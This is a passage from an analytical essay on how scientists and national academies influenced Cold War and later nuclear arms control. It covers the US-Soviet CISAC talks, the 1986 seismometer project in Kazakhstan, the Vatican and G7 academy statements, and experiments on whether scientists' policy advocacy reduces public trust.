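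The resemblance between the two drafts is better evidence than anyone's memory, because historians can compare the texts. But the Americans had written their draft with a campaign group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, and Garwin had also written to Andropov, so Moscow could have learned of the idea outside the talks. Reagan's speech had also given the Soviet Union a new reason to want weapons kept out of space. The talks probably influenced the terms of Andropov's offer more than his decision to make one.

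### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet underground nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American opponents of a test ban argued that the Soviet Union could cheat. That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that an outside group might set up seismometers inside the Soviet Union.

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), was working on a similar plan. He nearly gave up in early 1986 after learning that the Soviet foreign ministry would not accept it. Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation of American Scientists, advised him to try the Soviet academy instead. In March, Sagdeev and other academy representatives responded favourably to the plan at a meeting in Virginia.

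In April von Hippel went with a group of parliamentarians to see the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. They exchanged polite statements, and von Hippel could not tell whether they had accomplished anything. He then took the group to Velikhov, who began by asking, "Do you have any good ideas?" They arranged a workshop in Moscow for the following month.

Cochran presented his plan there. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reports that Velikhov consulted his colleagues, sought the government's approval over the weekend, and signed an agreement with the NRDC. On 9 July American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan and began setting up three stations around the main Soviet test site. Their Soviet colleagues had to wait two years to work in Nevada. Velikhov says they got permission only after he wrote to Reagan,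 at the suggestion of the head of the US Information Agency.

Some of this story is much better supported than the rest.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Americans recorded seismic data near the Soviet test site from July 1986 | The agreement, photographs and published measurements |
| Velikhov had discussed the idea with Gorbachev before Copenhagen | Velikhov's memory in 1997 |
| The Politburo still hesitated when the Americans were already in Kazakhstan | Velikhov's memory in 1997 |
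| The project helped to win votes in Congress for limits on testing | The order of events, and the memories of people who worked for those limits |

The participants' memories do not always match. In 1989 von Hippel dated the Copenhagen conversation to September 1985, but he and his colleagues now put it two months after the August moratorium began. They also quote Velikhov telling the conference that "we do not need anyone's permission". In 1997 Velikhov said he had already talked to Gorbachev and Akhromeyev by then, and got formal permission later. He may have cleared the initiative in advance and then presented it as private.

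The effect on Congress is plausible but hard to isolate. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Christopher Paine, who worked on the measure, called the result "an absolute shock to the system" in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*. He mentions the arrangement with the Soviet academy, but also Gorbachev's moratorium and his own decision to make the limit reciprocal so that nobody could call it unilateral disarmament. The Senate did not pass a moratorium until six years later.

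The scientific result depends less on anyone's memory. Velikhov explained that seismic waves lose much less strength in the hard rock of Kazakhstan than in the softer ground of Nevada. A Soviet explosion therefore produced stronger seismic signals abroad than an American one of the same size, which could explain why Americans accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the agreed 150-kiloton limit.

The project is an imperfect example of private dialogue between academies. It began with a signed agreement, and in 1987 Velikhov and Cochran took members of Congress and two journalists to see one of the stations. The American partner was a campaigning organisation, not an academy. Velikhov traced this work mostly to CISAC's meeting of March 1983, and the earlier talks may well have made him comfortable working with Americans. But he had founded a separate Committee of Soviet Scientists for such projects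 because some American groups did not want to deal with the official academy. Von Hippel and his colleagues concluded that demonstrations and visits attract far more attention than papers, which is a reason to doubt that private talks would have been enough.

### Had the leaders already decided?

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that scientists, doctors and peace campaigners changed Soviet policy from Khrushchev's time into Yeltsin's. He was answering observers who thought these groups had negligible influence and gave the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War. In a 2001 review, also titled *Unarmed Forces*, Herbert Abrams dismissed the importance of Reagan's hard line as "conservative mythology". Abrams had helped to found the doctors' movement that the book describes, so he was not a neutral judge.

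Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, explains the scientists' influence by how the Soviet state worked. Few people could reach the leader, but those who did could get their advice adopted without winning over a parliament or competing with many other lobbies. After 1989, he points out, campaigners could promote their ideas more freely but were less successful in getting them carried out. If he is right, scientists owed much of their influence to a political system that few of them would have wanted to preserve.

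In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) counts restraints on nuclear testing, limits on missile defence and Soviet acceptance of intrusive inspections among the transnational movement's full or partial successes. The ten main organisations he names include Pugwash, Greenpeace and the women's peace camps, but not CISAC, the academies' own committee. His work is therefore good evidence that informal contacts mattered, but weaker evidence that CISAC did. The same people often belonged to several groups, so nobody can divide the credit precisely.

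Evangelista also used Soviet archives. He quotes a draft memorandum, written for the Soviet academy's governing board in September 1972, which credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six arms treaties. The memorandum shows that Soviet scientists described their work this way within their own system. But it came from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the academy who had taken part in such contacts, and officials tend to report that their own projects have gone well.

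A less flattering explanation is that Soviet leaders had already made up their minds and used the scientists as cover. Gorbachev had announced his moratorium before Velikhov made any offer in Copenhagen, and he apparently hoped that world opinion would push the United States into joining it. American scientists in Kazakhstan were good publicity for this policy, and he could have disowned an academy's project more easily than a diplomatic agreement. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue that material decline drove the change in Soviet policy, which would mean that new ideas from abroad mattered much less. Evangelista accepts that the cost of the arms race was a reason for restraint.

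Velikhov's account of July 1986 does not fit well with the theory that the decision was already settled. He recalls that the Politburo wanted more discussion while the Americans were already in Kazakhstan, and that the defence ministry called it treason to let them so close to the test site. After the meeting, Gorbachev would neither approve the project nor stop it, and Velikhov carried on. Velikhov had an obvious reason to remember himself as the person who took the risk. But von Hippel had reported the foreign ministry's earlier resistance eight years before the interview in which Velikhov gave this account, which is some separate support for the idea that the government was divided.

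The scientists also lost arguments. Velikhov and his colleagues told the leadership that SDI would not work and that the Soviet Union could counter it cheaply. This persuaded Gorbachev enough that he announced he would not build a matching system. But he still refused to make large cuts in long-range missiles without limits on SDI, because his ministries feared that the Americans might succeed. "I was not strong enough to counteract it," Velikhov said. If the scientists had only been providing cover, they would hardly have pressed for something their leaders did not want.

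Economic decline can explain why Gorbachev wanted to slow the arms race, but not why he let American seismologists work in Kazakhstan, an idea that several scientists had developed and his own foreign ministry had rejected. Most likely, he had a general aim, and scientists offered him a way to pursue it that officials would not have suggested.

### The price of a government's trust

A speaker in Rome in 1989 argued that academies can do factual work because their governments trust them. Trust certainly helped CISAC. Either government could have stopped the delegations from travelling, and the US academy and many participants in its exchanges received public money. But both academies made sacrifices for that trust, and the Soviet academy's were far greater.

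In January 1980 the Soviet government banished Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky. He was a physicist who had helped to develop the Soviet hydrogen bomb and then become the country's best-known dissident. Within days the academy's Presidium condemned him for "bringing discredit to the high calling of a Soviet scientist", as *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (A Chronicle of Current Events, 2023) reports, citing *Pravda*. CISAC's early meetings therefore took place without the Soviet academician who knew most about nuclear weapons and was least afraid of the government. When Sakharov returned to public life at the Moscow forum in February 1987, he argued that the Soviet Union should stop making missile cuts depend on SDI. Velikhov had failed to convince the leadership of this.

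In a limited protest, the US academy's council voted 10 to 3 in February 1980 to suspend joint seminars, workshops and new projects with the Soviet academy for six months, according to Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980). The suspension immediately stopped a meeting on lasers in Arizona, to which the organisers had invited twenty American and fifteen Soviet scientists. The council let each scientist decide, as a matter of conscience, whether to make individual visits. It said it saw no long-term benefit in adjusting exchanges to every political event, but its members had repeatedly asked it to act.

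The council kept extending the suspension until 1985. But it exempted the security talks, which it considered of the highest importance, as the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) explains. So the academy founded CISAC and approached Moscow about it within a few months of starting the boycott. The exemption was reasonable given the danger of nuclear war, but it spared the one project the Soviet leadership valued enough to debate in the party secretariat. The Soviet academy told the Central Committee that an official of the US academy saw the talks as a way to restore the meetings the Americans had broken off.

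By 1985 the council had concluded that its contacts were too weak to help persecuted scientists, and it resumed full cooperation. This achieved little at first because the Soviet academy would take up only the cases of its own former employees, who made up less than a tenth of the names on American lists. In 1988, when the Soviet Union was letting many more people emigrate, the academy's president admitted at a joint press conference that the country's record on human rights was unsatisfactory. Gorbachev's reforms probably did more to bring about these changes than either the boycott or its end.

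Nine years before the boycott, the US academy had faced a dispute over its secret military research for its own government. Richard Lewontin, a geneticist elected in 1968, objected to this work. In *Why I Resigned from the National Academy of Sciences*, Lewontin (1971) complained that most members could not find out what the academy's working groups were doing, and that sometimes even the project titles were classified. The vice president, George Kistiakowsky, read out sanitised titles such as "Summer Study on Aircraft Communication". When Lewontin asked who was checking the work, more than one member told him to "trust Kisty".

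At the annual meeting in April 1971, Lewontin moved that the academy give up secret work. A newly elected mathematician described the debate in The New York Review of Books. One speaker suggested that members without security clearance should resign. The members voted to adjourn in the middle of the discussion, and Lewontin left the academy.

Lewontin believed that the academy would never risk alienating the government by refusing secret work. He also thought it was a political act to answer a ministry's technical questions without asking how it would use the answers. As an example, he imagined the academy's committee on mine warfare studying how to mine the Vietnamese harbour of Haiphong. His wider argument called for a social revolution and will not persuade most academicians. But it is difficult to answer his complaint that members lend their reputations to everything the academy does,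 yet cannot object to projects they are forbidden to know about.

CISAC's talks were less secret than this, since they had no official status and the academy knew about them. But academy members still had to trust a few colleagues, many of whom had worked for the government, to give good advice in their name. Lewontin had singled out Doty, later one of CISAC's leading members, as someone with a friend in the White House, Henry Kissinger. Such friendships help advice reach officials, but they also make it harder to be sure that the adviser would tell them something unwelcome.

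### Advice that nobody outside can check

The National Academies defend private dialogue by arguing that many issues are too politically sensitive for formal channels. The 1986 minutes support this argument, since Kokoshin and Lederberg both offered opinions that would have been awkward in public. Velikhov could also present ideas at home as his own, which probably made them easier for Soviet officers to accept.

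Pugwash and the Dartmouth Conferences, both series of unofficial meetings, already existed when CISAC began, so the National Academies go too far when they add that it provided communication "when no other channel existed". CISAC was still justified because it was better connected than most channels.

The public also has to take the results on trust. If CISAC privately gave an administration bad advice, no outside reviewer would see it, whereas reviewers do see the advice in the committee's published studies. Even the National Research Council's history omits the content of thirty meetings, on the ground that they covered too many topics for a short report.

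Secrecy can also make participants look more successful than they were, because successes tend to appear in memoirs while records of useless meetings stay private. An academy could reduce this problem by promising to release its minutes after, say, twenty-five years. Most of the officials involved would have retired by then, and participants could still speak freely during the talks. The 1986 minutes are now public and contain little that could embarrass anyone today.

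### China, India and Russia

In the late 1980s Panofsky tried to repeat the talks with Soviet scientists in China, which had not yet joined any international agreement on nuclear arms control. Frank Press arranged this with Zhou Guangzhao, president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Panofsky met a group of Chinese scientists on 23 May 1988, as the historian Zuoyue Wang recounts in *Controlled Exchanges* (2019). China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the test ban in 1996. This does not prove that the dialogue had any influence, because the Chinese government had other reasons for both decisions.

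Evangelista doubts that the Soviet experience transfers easily to China. Unofficial contacts with Soviet scientists were valuable because they were rare, whereas Americans and Chinese have many other ways to meet. China's economy has been growing relative to America's, so the cost of weapons may put less pressure on Chinese leaders than it did on Soviet leaders. It is also unclear whether Chinese scientists have the access to their leaders that Velikhov had, or whether those leaders could overrule the military on the scientists' advice.

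The National Academies' *Committee on International Security and Arms Control* dates CISAC's dialogue with India to 1999, although the academies have also given the year as 1998. Either date is close to India's nuclear tests of May 1998. An unofficial channel should be most useful when official relations are tense, as they were after the tests, but there is much less public evidence about these talks than about the Soviet ones.

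CISAC still presents all three dialogues as active. The National Academies say the Russian one covers nuclear stability, missile defence, space, long-range conventional weapons, cyber security and nonproliferation, with experts from the Russian Academy of Sciences and other institutions. The physicist Persis Drell chairs the committee. Its vice chair, Rose Gottemoeller, was the chief American negotiator of New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons. Other members have run a weapons laboratory or held senior posts in intelligence and the State Department. The members know the subject and the people in charge of it, but so many former officials may find it hard to imagine policies that their old departments would reject.

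These descriptions are undated and do not show how often the dialogues are held. According to her National Academies biography, one member, Mariana Budjeryn, has taken part regularly in the Russian talks since July 2020. But the biography still describes a book due in December 2022 as forthcoming, so it is poor evidence that the talks have continued at the same pace during the war in Ukraine. In 2025 and 2026, as in the 1980s, the public mostly has to take the committee's word that the talks are taking place.

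Academies can reveal more than this without exposing anyone. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which is separate from the National Academy, held private talks on nuclear stability in Shanghai and Beijing on 7–11 July 2025. It published the dates, the subject and the names of its partners in its *Fall 2025 Bulletin*. Amaldi was willing to reveal roughly as much about his own meetings in 1988.

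## What have academies' public statements on weapons achieved?

Outsiders can check what academies asked for in public statements, which they can't do with private talks. It is much harder to tell whether a government did anything as a result. The Amaldi Conferences ruled out joint declarations, but in the early 1980s academies and their members issued several about nuclear war, and Edoardo Amaldi worked on one.

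### Fourteen scientists and four leaders

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences advises the pope. Physics Today reported in April 1982 that the academy had 70 members from around the world, only a few of them Catholics. Two years earlier, John Paul II had asked its president, the Brazilian biologist Carlos Chagas, for suggestions about nuclear war. Chagas brought together a working group that included Amaldi, the physicist Victor Weisskopf and the Harvard doctors Howard Hiatt and Alexander Leaf.

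In October 1981 fourteen scientists, not all of them academy members, met at the Vatican and unanimously approved a statement. John Paul II (1981) passed it on to the president of the UN General Assembly in *Letter of His Holiness John Paul II to H.E. Ismat T. Kittani*.

The scientists made a medical argument. They cited an official study which estimated that a one-megaton explosion over a city of about two million people would kill 250,000 and severely injure 500,000. If the area had 18,000 hospital beds, at most 5,000 would remain usable, enough for one in a hundred of the severely injured. The scientists also described a 20-year-old man burned in a car accident. A Boston hospital gave him 140 litres of plasma and operated on him six times, but he died on the 33rd day.

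Doctors are well placed to supply such facts, which countered talk at the time of surviving or winning a nuclear war. The group admitted that its members could not "discuss security issues with expertise". But it also wrote that nobody should ever use nuclear weapons in war and that governments should make gradual, balanced cuts in their number. The number of hospital beds does not show that cuts would help. If nuclear weapons deter war, cuts might make war more or less likely, and a burns specialist has no way of knowing which.

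The pope's covering letter was less careful than the statement. The scientists had written that radiation would cause brain damage in many of the people exposed to it before birth. In his letter, the pope wrote of brain damage in "huge sectors of the population". Anyone who read only the letter would have misunderstood what the group had found.

Delegations then took the statement to the leaders of four nuclear powers. Time's *Nuclear pacifists question the “just war” theory* reports that they met Ronald Reagan, François Mitterrand, Margaret Thatcher and Leonid Brezhnev on successive days. Few scientists could have arranged these meetings without the pope's help.

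Weisskopf told Physics Today that the meeting with Reagan lasted about fifteen minutes and that the president did not ask the visitors to sit down. Reagan agreed that preventing nuclear war was extremely important but said the United States had to negotiate from a position of strength, which it did not yet have. The other three leaders gave the scientists more time, and the French and the Soviets were friendlier. Brezhnev said his government was willing to work further with the Vatican on the subject. That was easy for him to offer, since the scientists deplored talk of winning a nuclear war, and such talk was causing the most trouble for Reagan. Neither magazine reports that any of the four changed a policy.

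### Two texts from 1982

The US academy took a position in its own name on 27 April 1982. In a resolution reprinted in Science for Peace's *National Academy Of Sciences Resolution* (1982), it called on the president, Congress and their counterparts abroad to seek verifiable cuts in nuclear weapons "without preconditions". It also asked them to observe existing agreements, including SALT II, a treaty on long-range weapons that the United States had signed but not ratified.

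Before these requests, the resolution gives a list of facts that includes the claim that any use of nuclear weapons would "very likely" escalate to general nuclear war. Many strategists agreed, but nobody could test this prediction about how frightened leaders would behave. In Weinberg's terms it goes beyond science, but the academy put it in the same list as the number of people a nuclear war could kill.

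Talks between the superpowers on long-range weapons opened two months later. The resolution probably had little to do with this, because Reagan had promised such talks the previous November and was facing a large popular movement for a freeze on nuclear weapons. In Canada, the campaign group Science for Peace appealed to the Academy of Sciences of the Royal Society of Canada, which endorsed the resolution in June and informed the prime minister.

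In September the Pontifical Academy invited the presidents of other academies to Rome. Presidents or representatives of 36 academies took part, according to Crisis Magazine's *Statement by Religious Leaders* (1983). They presented the pope with the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Declaration on Prevention of Nuclear War* (1982). Its factual part begins by putting the arsenals at about 50,000 weapons, with the combined explosive power of a million Hiroshima bombs, or three tons of TNT for every person alive. The participants saw no prospect of defending cities, since a single weapon that got through could cause massive destruction.

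The academies' representatives went further on policy than the American academy had in April. They called on all nations never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and said that as long as such weapons existed, their only purpose must be to deter nuclear war. Three months earlier the Soviet Union had promised not to use nuclear weapons first, while NATO kept the option of using them to stop a Soviet invasion. The representatives therefore supported the Soviet position on first use against several of their own governments, although they also criticised "excessive conventional forces", which was a western complaint.

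It is difficult to know how many scientists supported the declaration. After the meeting, Howard Hiatt sent it to the American biochemist Marshall Nirenberg, a member of the Pontifical Academy, and asked him to sign it, assuring him that there had been "virtual unanimity". An academy's president could agree to a text in Rome without asking the members at home, so the figure of 36 academies is weak evidence of what their thousands of members thought.

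Some participants were also involved in the confidential talks between the American and Soviet academies. In January 1983 Spurgeon Keeny of CISAC and Yevgeny Velikhov of the Soviet academy were among six scientists who explained the declaration to eleven religious leaders in Vienna. Velikhov was in Washington for CISAC's talks two months later, which counts against the idea that speaking in public ruins a private channel.

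The religious leaders supported the call for verifiable disarmament but rejected part of the reasoning. The scientists had accepted deterrence for the time being, whereas the clergy said genuine peace could not be based on mutually assured destruction. The clergy accepted what the scientists said about the effects of the weapons and came to their own view of the policy, which is probably how a scientific statement should work.

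The 1982 declaration has had its most lasting influence inside the academy that arranged it, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. In April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the academy's council issued another warning. It repeated almost word for word the 1982 sentence about more countries acquiring nuclear weapons, but added terrorist groups.

### The statements for G7 summits

Since 2005 the academies of the G7 countries have written joint statements for their leaders' annual summit. The host country's academy leads the drafting, which takes several months. According to the German news service idw, the academies choose subjects that are linked to the summit's agenda and need international cooperation. In 2025 the academies gave the statements to the Canadian government, and the leaders' personal envoys, known as sherpas, passed them to the other capitals.

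An academy may refuse to sign a joint statement. The Royal Society's *G-Science Academies meetings* describes this as exceptional, but it seems to have happened in May 2025. The Royal Society of Canada lists three statements from that month, on technology, on migration, and on climate and health. The Royal Society's *G7 science academies release 2025 statements on advancing science for society* (2025) says the Society signed two, and does not mention the one on migration. It gives no reason, though migration was a bitter political issue in Britain. The right to abstain lets six academies issue a statement without weakening it to get the seventh to sign.

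The academies issued these statements for nearly two decades before one addressed nuclear weapons, in April 2024. Italy was hosting the G7 that year, and the Lincei, the academy that had set up the first counterpart to CISAC, led the drafting. *Science academies encourage G7 leaders to prioritize nuclear arms control* (Means, 2024) attributes the choice of topic to the war in Ukraine and to Vladimir Putin's statement, in an interview shortly beforehand, that Russia was ready to use nuclear weapons if its sovereignty was threatened.

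Most of the G7 science academies' *Nuclear Arms Control* (2024) summarizes what a nuclear war would do. Even a war between countries with smaller arsenals might soon kill up to hundreds of millions of people. Soot could also reduce harvests and fish catches, though the academies acknowledged uncertainty about how much would reach the stratosphere. They wrote that past reductions in arsenals came mainly through treaties with monitoring, and that scientists should explain the effects of nuclear war, develop ways to verify agreements and support governments trying to disarm.

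The academies made only one direct request, which was that G7 leaders "once more reaffirm" their commitment to a world without nuclear weapons and take the necessary steps towards it safely. They did not say which steps, though they could have named New START, which was due to expire in February 2026, or the test ban.

All seven national academies signed the statement on nuclear weapons, including the Royal Society, despite its old rule against giving opinions as a body. The British Academy, which covers the social and political sciences, signed the accompanying statement on artificial intelligence but is not among the signatories of the nuclear statement, which is the more political of the two.

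The Lincei's foreign secretary, Maria Cristina Marcuzzo, told Means that officials had assured her the summit would discuss several of the academies' subjects. She gave AI and the war in Ukraine as examples but did not mention arms control.

### Autonomous weapons, data and satellites

The 2024 statement on AI is longer and in most places more definite. It appears in *Science for the Future* (2024), which contains all the G7 science academies' statements for that year. The academies ask for legally enforced standards for AI-generated content and for protection of powerful systems against cyber and physical attacks. They also expect developers to need formal safety guarantees before releasing systems that are harder for people to control.

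Their position on autonomous weapons is much more cautious. They warn that such weapons could make it easier to start a conflict, set off an arms race or fall into the hands of terrorists. They report that some people want a ban and others want strict rules with human oversight, and call for quick action without choosing between the two. This falls short of Pielke's honest broker, who would explain what each option is likely to achieve. A minister who already knew that people disagreed about a ban would learn almost nothing from their paragraph.

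The 2025 statement on advanced technologies and data security came closest to the subject of weapons that year, but its title refers to the security of data. Sir Mark Walport, the Royal Society's foreign secretary, introduced it by discussing AI's benefits and risks, its ethical use and equal access to it, and did not mention weapons.

In May 2026 the G7 science academies chose the Arctic, brain health and large groups of satellites as the topics of their statements. They did not return to arms control, although New START had expired three months earlier. The satellite statement has some bearing on security, since armed forces also depend on satellites. The G7 science academies (2026) expected about 80,000 communications satellites over the next ten years, and were alarmed by a proposal to put data centres on a million more. According to the National Academy of Sciences, the academies' requests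 were about collisions, falling debris and interference with astronomy, and they wanted a treaty on these problems.

President Macron met the academies' representatives before the summit. Science Japan's *Seven National Academies of Science Summit in Paris* (2026) reports that he discussed the recommendations and reaffirmed his commitment to free and open science. The leaders then issued nine declarations at Évian, none of them on space. Aerospace America's *How to advance the S7's recommendations on large satellite constellations* points out that the French government moved the subject to a separate space summit in September. That summit was also about the space economy and sovereignty. So the academies got their subject discussed, but at a less prominent meeting with more competition from other interests.

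### Counting matches

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies, has tried to measure how well academies' statements match what leaders later say. Its paper *A comparative analysis of themes across S- and G-Statements* (2024) compares 46 statements by academies with 76 texts issued by leaders at G7, G8 and G20 summits between 2013 and 2023. The consultant who collected them identified 42 themes, such as biodiversity or open access to data, and recorded for each year whether each side treated a theme as major, mentioned it in passing or left it out. The results fell into four patterns.

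| Pattern | Examples |
|---|---|
| Academies and leaders take up the subject together | Climate change, Covid-19 |
| Academies take it up first | Neglected tropical diseases, public involvement in science |
| Academies take it up, but leaders show little interest | Neuroscience, how to assess researchers |
| Leaders take it up first or more often | Artificial intelligence, economic growth |

The second pattern is the most encouraging for academies. In 2015, for example, they published a statement on neglected tropical diseases, and leaders gave the subject prominence that year and the next. But Germany hosted the 2015 summit, and academies link their statements to the host's agenda, so the German government may have raised the subject first.

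Other matches have a common cause, such as Covid-19 in 2020, which leaders would have addressed without any prompting from academies. Some matches are almost certain to occur by chance, because leaders' texts are long and cover many subjects. The leaders mentioned energy in all eleven years, so any academy statement on energy would match even if no leader had read it. The analysis itself reports only a weak relationship there.

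A match on a theme also does not mean that leaders agreed with the academies. If academies called for a ban on autonomous weapons and leaders announced that they were buying more of them, the two texts would still match. A statement may have had an effect even where there is no match, for example if an envoy used an academy's argument in a meeting that left no published record.

The report's method section states that the study tests only for correlation. The preface makes a stronger claim, that academies "can bring emerging issues to the forefront". The partnership that paid for the study is made up of academies, so the method section deserves more weight.

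Better evidence would be a specific proposal that appeared first in an academy's statement and later in a text by leaders, ideally with drafts or interviews showing how it got there. The similarity between the American physicists' draft treaty on space weapons and the Soviet one was evidence of this kind.

We can learn little about weapons from this, because the 42 themes do not include them. The analysis notes that security is common in leaders' texts but rare in academies' texts. It suggests that governments may get such advice elsewhere, or that academies may deliberately leave it out. The period it covers also ended the year before the nuclear statement.

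Extending the study to 2024 would not help much to show whether the academies influenced the G7 leaders. The leaders had already committed themselves to a world without nuclear weapons at Hiroshima in May 2023, and the academies asked them to do so again. If the leaders repeated the pledge, they might have done so without being asked.

### Are such texts worth signing?

Critics of joint statements say that academies have to be vague in order to agree, and that they use up their authority on texts that commit nobody to anything. The 2024 statement is a good example, because the academies, with many verification experts among their members, asked for less than governments had already put in writing. Grego (2023), in *G7 Leaders' Statement on Nuclear Disarmament a Good Start, More Action Needed*, welcomed the fact that the leaders at Hiroshima had renounced nuclear testing and had expressed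 urgency about the test ban treaty and a ban on producing material for bombs. In a later text, the G7 urged Russia to ratify the test ban again and promised to keep paying for the treaty's monitoring network.

But the need for agreement cannot be the whole explanation, because a much larger and more divided group was more specific in 1982.

| Request | US academy, April 1982 | 36 academies, September 1982 | G7 academies, April 2024 |
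|---|---|---|---|
| No first use of nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No |
| Negotiate verifiable cuts | Yes | Yes | Described as the best method, but not requested |
| Keep to existing treaties | Yes, naming SALT II | Yes | No |
| Eliminate nuclear weapons | No | As an ultimate goal | Yes, without steps or dates |

In 2024 the academies were addressing their own governments. Three of those governments have nuclear weapons and the other four rely on American ones for protection, so any specific request would have meant criticising at least one government's policy. In 1982 the participants were guests of the pope and addressed the whole world, which made it easier to be blunt. The Soviet representatives also risked nothing by asking for a policy that Moscow had just adopted.

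Defenders of joint statements reply that these statements put a subject on the agenda and give officials something to cite. The first claim is weak for 2024, because nuclear disarmament was already on the G7's agenda. Its leaders had issued a document on the subject the year before, and its officials publish an annual statement on arms control. The claim is stronger for 1981, when four leaders heard the scientists' medical evidence within days.

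The second claim is more plausible. A diplomat who wants money for verification research can show a reluctant finance ministry that seven national academies consider it important. A short text that nobody disputes is better for this purpose than a long one. There seems to be no public record of an official using the nuclear statement this way, but such arguments are usually made in private and leave little record.

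The statement did attract press attention because it was unusual. Science|Business' *G7 science academies call on governments to discuss nuclear arms control* (2024) led with the fact that the academies had never before made the subject a priority. An annual statement would have been less newsworthy. The statement might have had more effect if the academies had not released it with five others, including one on cultural heritage.

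Academies can do more for officials by giving them something they lack. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, has had no scientific advisory board since it took effect in 1975. No member state objected to having one, but they had not agreed on how it should work. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024) describes how it and the US National Academies therefore tested one proposed design. They opened an online discussion in November 2023, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste in early 2024 to consider AI's effects on biological security, and then reported to the treaty's members on both the subject and the procedure. The trial showed diplomats how such a board could operate, which another statement calling for one could not have done.

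## Does speaking on policy cost scientists the public's trust?

When seven academies sign a statement on nuclear weapons, they put their reputations behind a policy. Most participants at the Auckland meeting in 2017 thought that academies would lose their influence on governments if they advocated openly. Researchers have tested a related worry, that the public would lose trust, by showing ordinary citizens, mostly Americans, a scientist or journal expressing a political opinion and then measuring their trust. The loss of trust ranges from none to very large, depending on who speaks and whether they back a policy or a candidate.

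### A scientist, an academy and science as a whole

People may trust a physicist but not her academy, or trust both and still doubt scientists in general. *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States* distinguishes trust in individual scientists, or groups of them, from trust in scientific methods and trust in the institutions of science. People arguing about advocacy often overlook these differences. A physicist who signs a petition may be willing to lose some people's respect, but her academy may lose it too, without having had any say in her decision.

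Frank Press, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, believed that politicians would have dismissed any academy report on the SDI missile shield, even one by a balanced committee, because about 60% of the members had signed a petition against SDI. He said this in 2006, when Roger Pielke asked him why the academy had never studied SDI during his presidency. Pielke recounts the exchange in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*.

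Nobody can check Press's claim about SDI, because the academy never wrote the report. Consensus studies are meant to be independent of members' own opinions. The academy had also called for cuts in nuclear weapons in its own name in 1982, and ten years later a Republican president's national security adviser still asked it what to do with surplus plutonium. Taking a political stand evidently did not disqualify it from advising on at least some questions about weapons. Press may still have been right about SDI, because the petition took a side on the programme that the report would have assessed.

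An institution can also keep the public's trust when the government it advises loses some of it. In *Trust in scientific institutions and experts*, Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen (2024) analysed five Finnish surveys from the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic. Trust in science and the main scientific institutions stayed high, although trust in the health ministry fell early on. This is somewhat reassuring for academies that work closely with ministries, at least in a country where most people already trust scientists.

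### One scientist with an opinion

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment on whether advocacy reduces public trust in scientists. They published the results in 2017. Kotcher had seen this worry at the US National Academy of Sciences, where he spent four years as a communications officer before moving to George Mason, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*.

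Researchers asked more than 1,200 American adults to read the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, as one of the researchers explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* The post came in six versions with different levels of advocacy. In two of them, Wilson backed a specific policy, either limiting carbon dioxide from coal-burning power plants or building more nuclear plants. He lost credibility only when he called for nuclear plants, PsyPost reports. None of the versions reduced trust in climate scientists as a group.

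It seems more likely that readers rated Wilson lower because they disliked the policy, or did not expect it from a climate scientist, than because it was specific. PsyPost concluded that people object when a scientist endorses a specific policy, but limiting emissions from coal plants is also specific, and endorsing it did not lower Wilson's ratings.

The experiment was also too small to rule out modest losses. Researchers usually measure such effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. An experiment needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. With 1,200 participants split among six versions, this one had about 200 people per version, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. It would usually have missed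 a loss half that size.

Kotcher and his colleagues hoped to replace some of the intuition and anecdote in scientists' arguments about advocacy with evidence, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017). Simon Donner, a scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings in a commentary but warned his colleagues not to treat them as "a green light".

A larger experiment by some of the same researchers supports the idea that the effect on trust depends on the policy. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, showed 2,453 Americans a scientist who only gave information, proposed an uncontroversial solution or proposed a controversial one. The subject was flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. They later found errors in their data and published new figures in Beall, Myers and colleagues (2019), *Correction*. Compared with information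 alone, a controversial proposal lowered the credibility score by 0.38 for flu but raised it by 0.26 for severe weather. For climate change it made almost no difference. Part of the effect depended on whether readers thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

The climate results alone gave no reason to expect the loss of trust over flu, so any of these figures could mislead if applied directly to a subject like missile defence.

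Protest seems to reduce trust in scientists slightly more than policy advice does. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which each participant read about two environmental scientists, one of them an activist. In the first, with 491 Americans, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave public lectures and talked to the media. Participants thought the activist was slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but equally persuasive. The estimated effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, which is probably too small for Kotcher's experiment to have detected.

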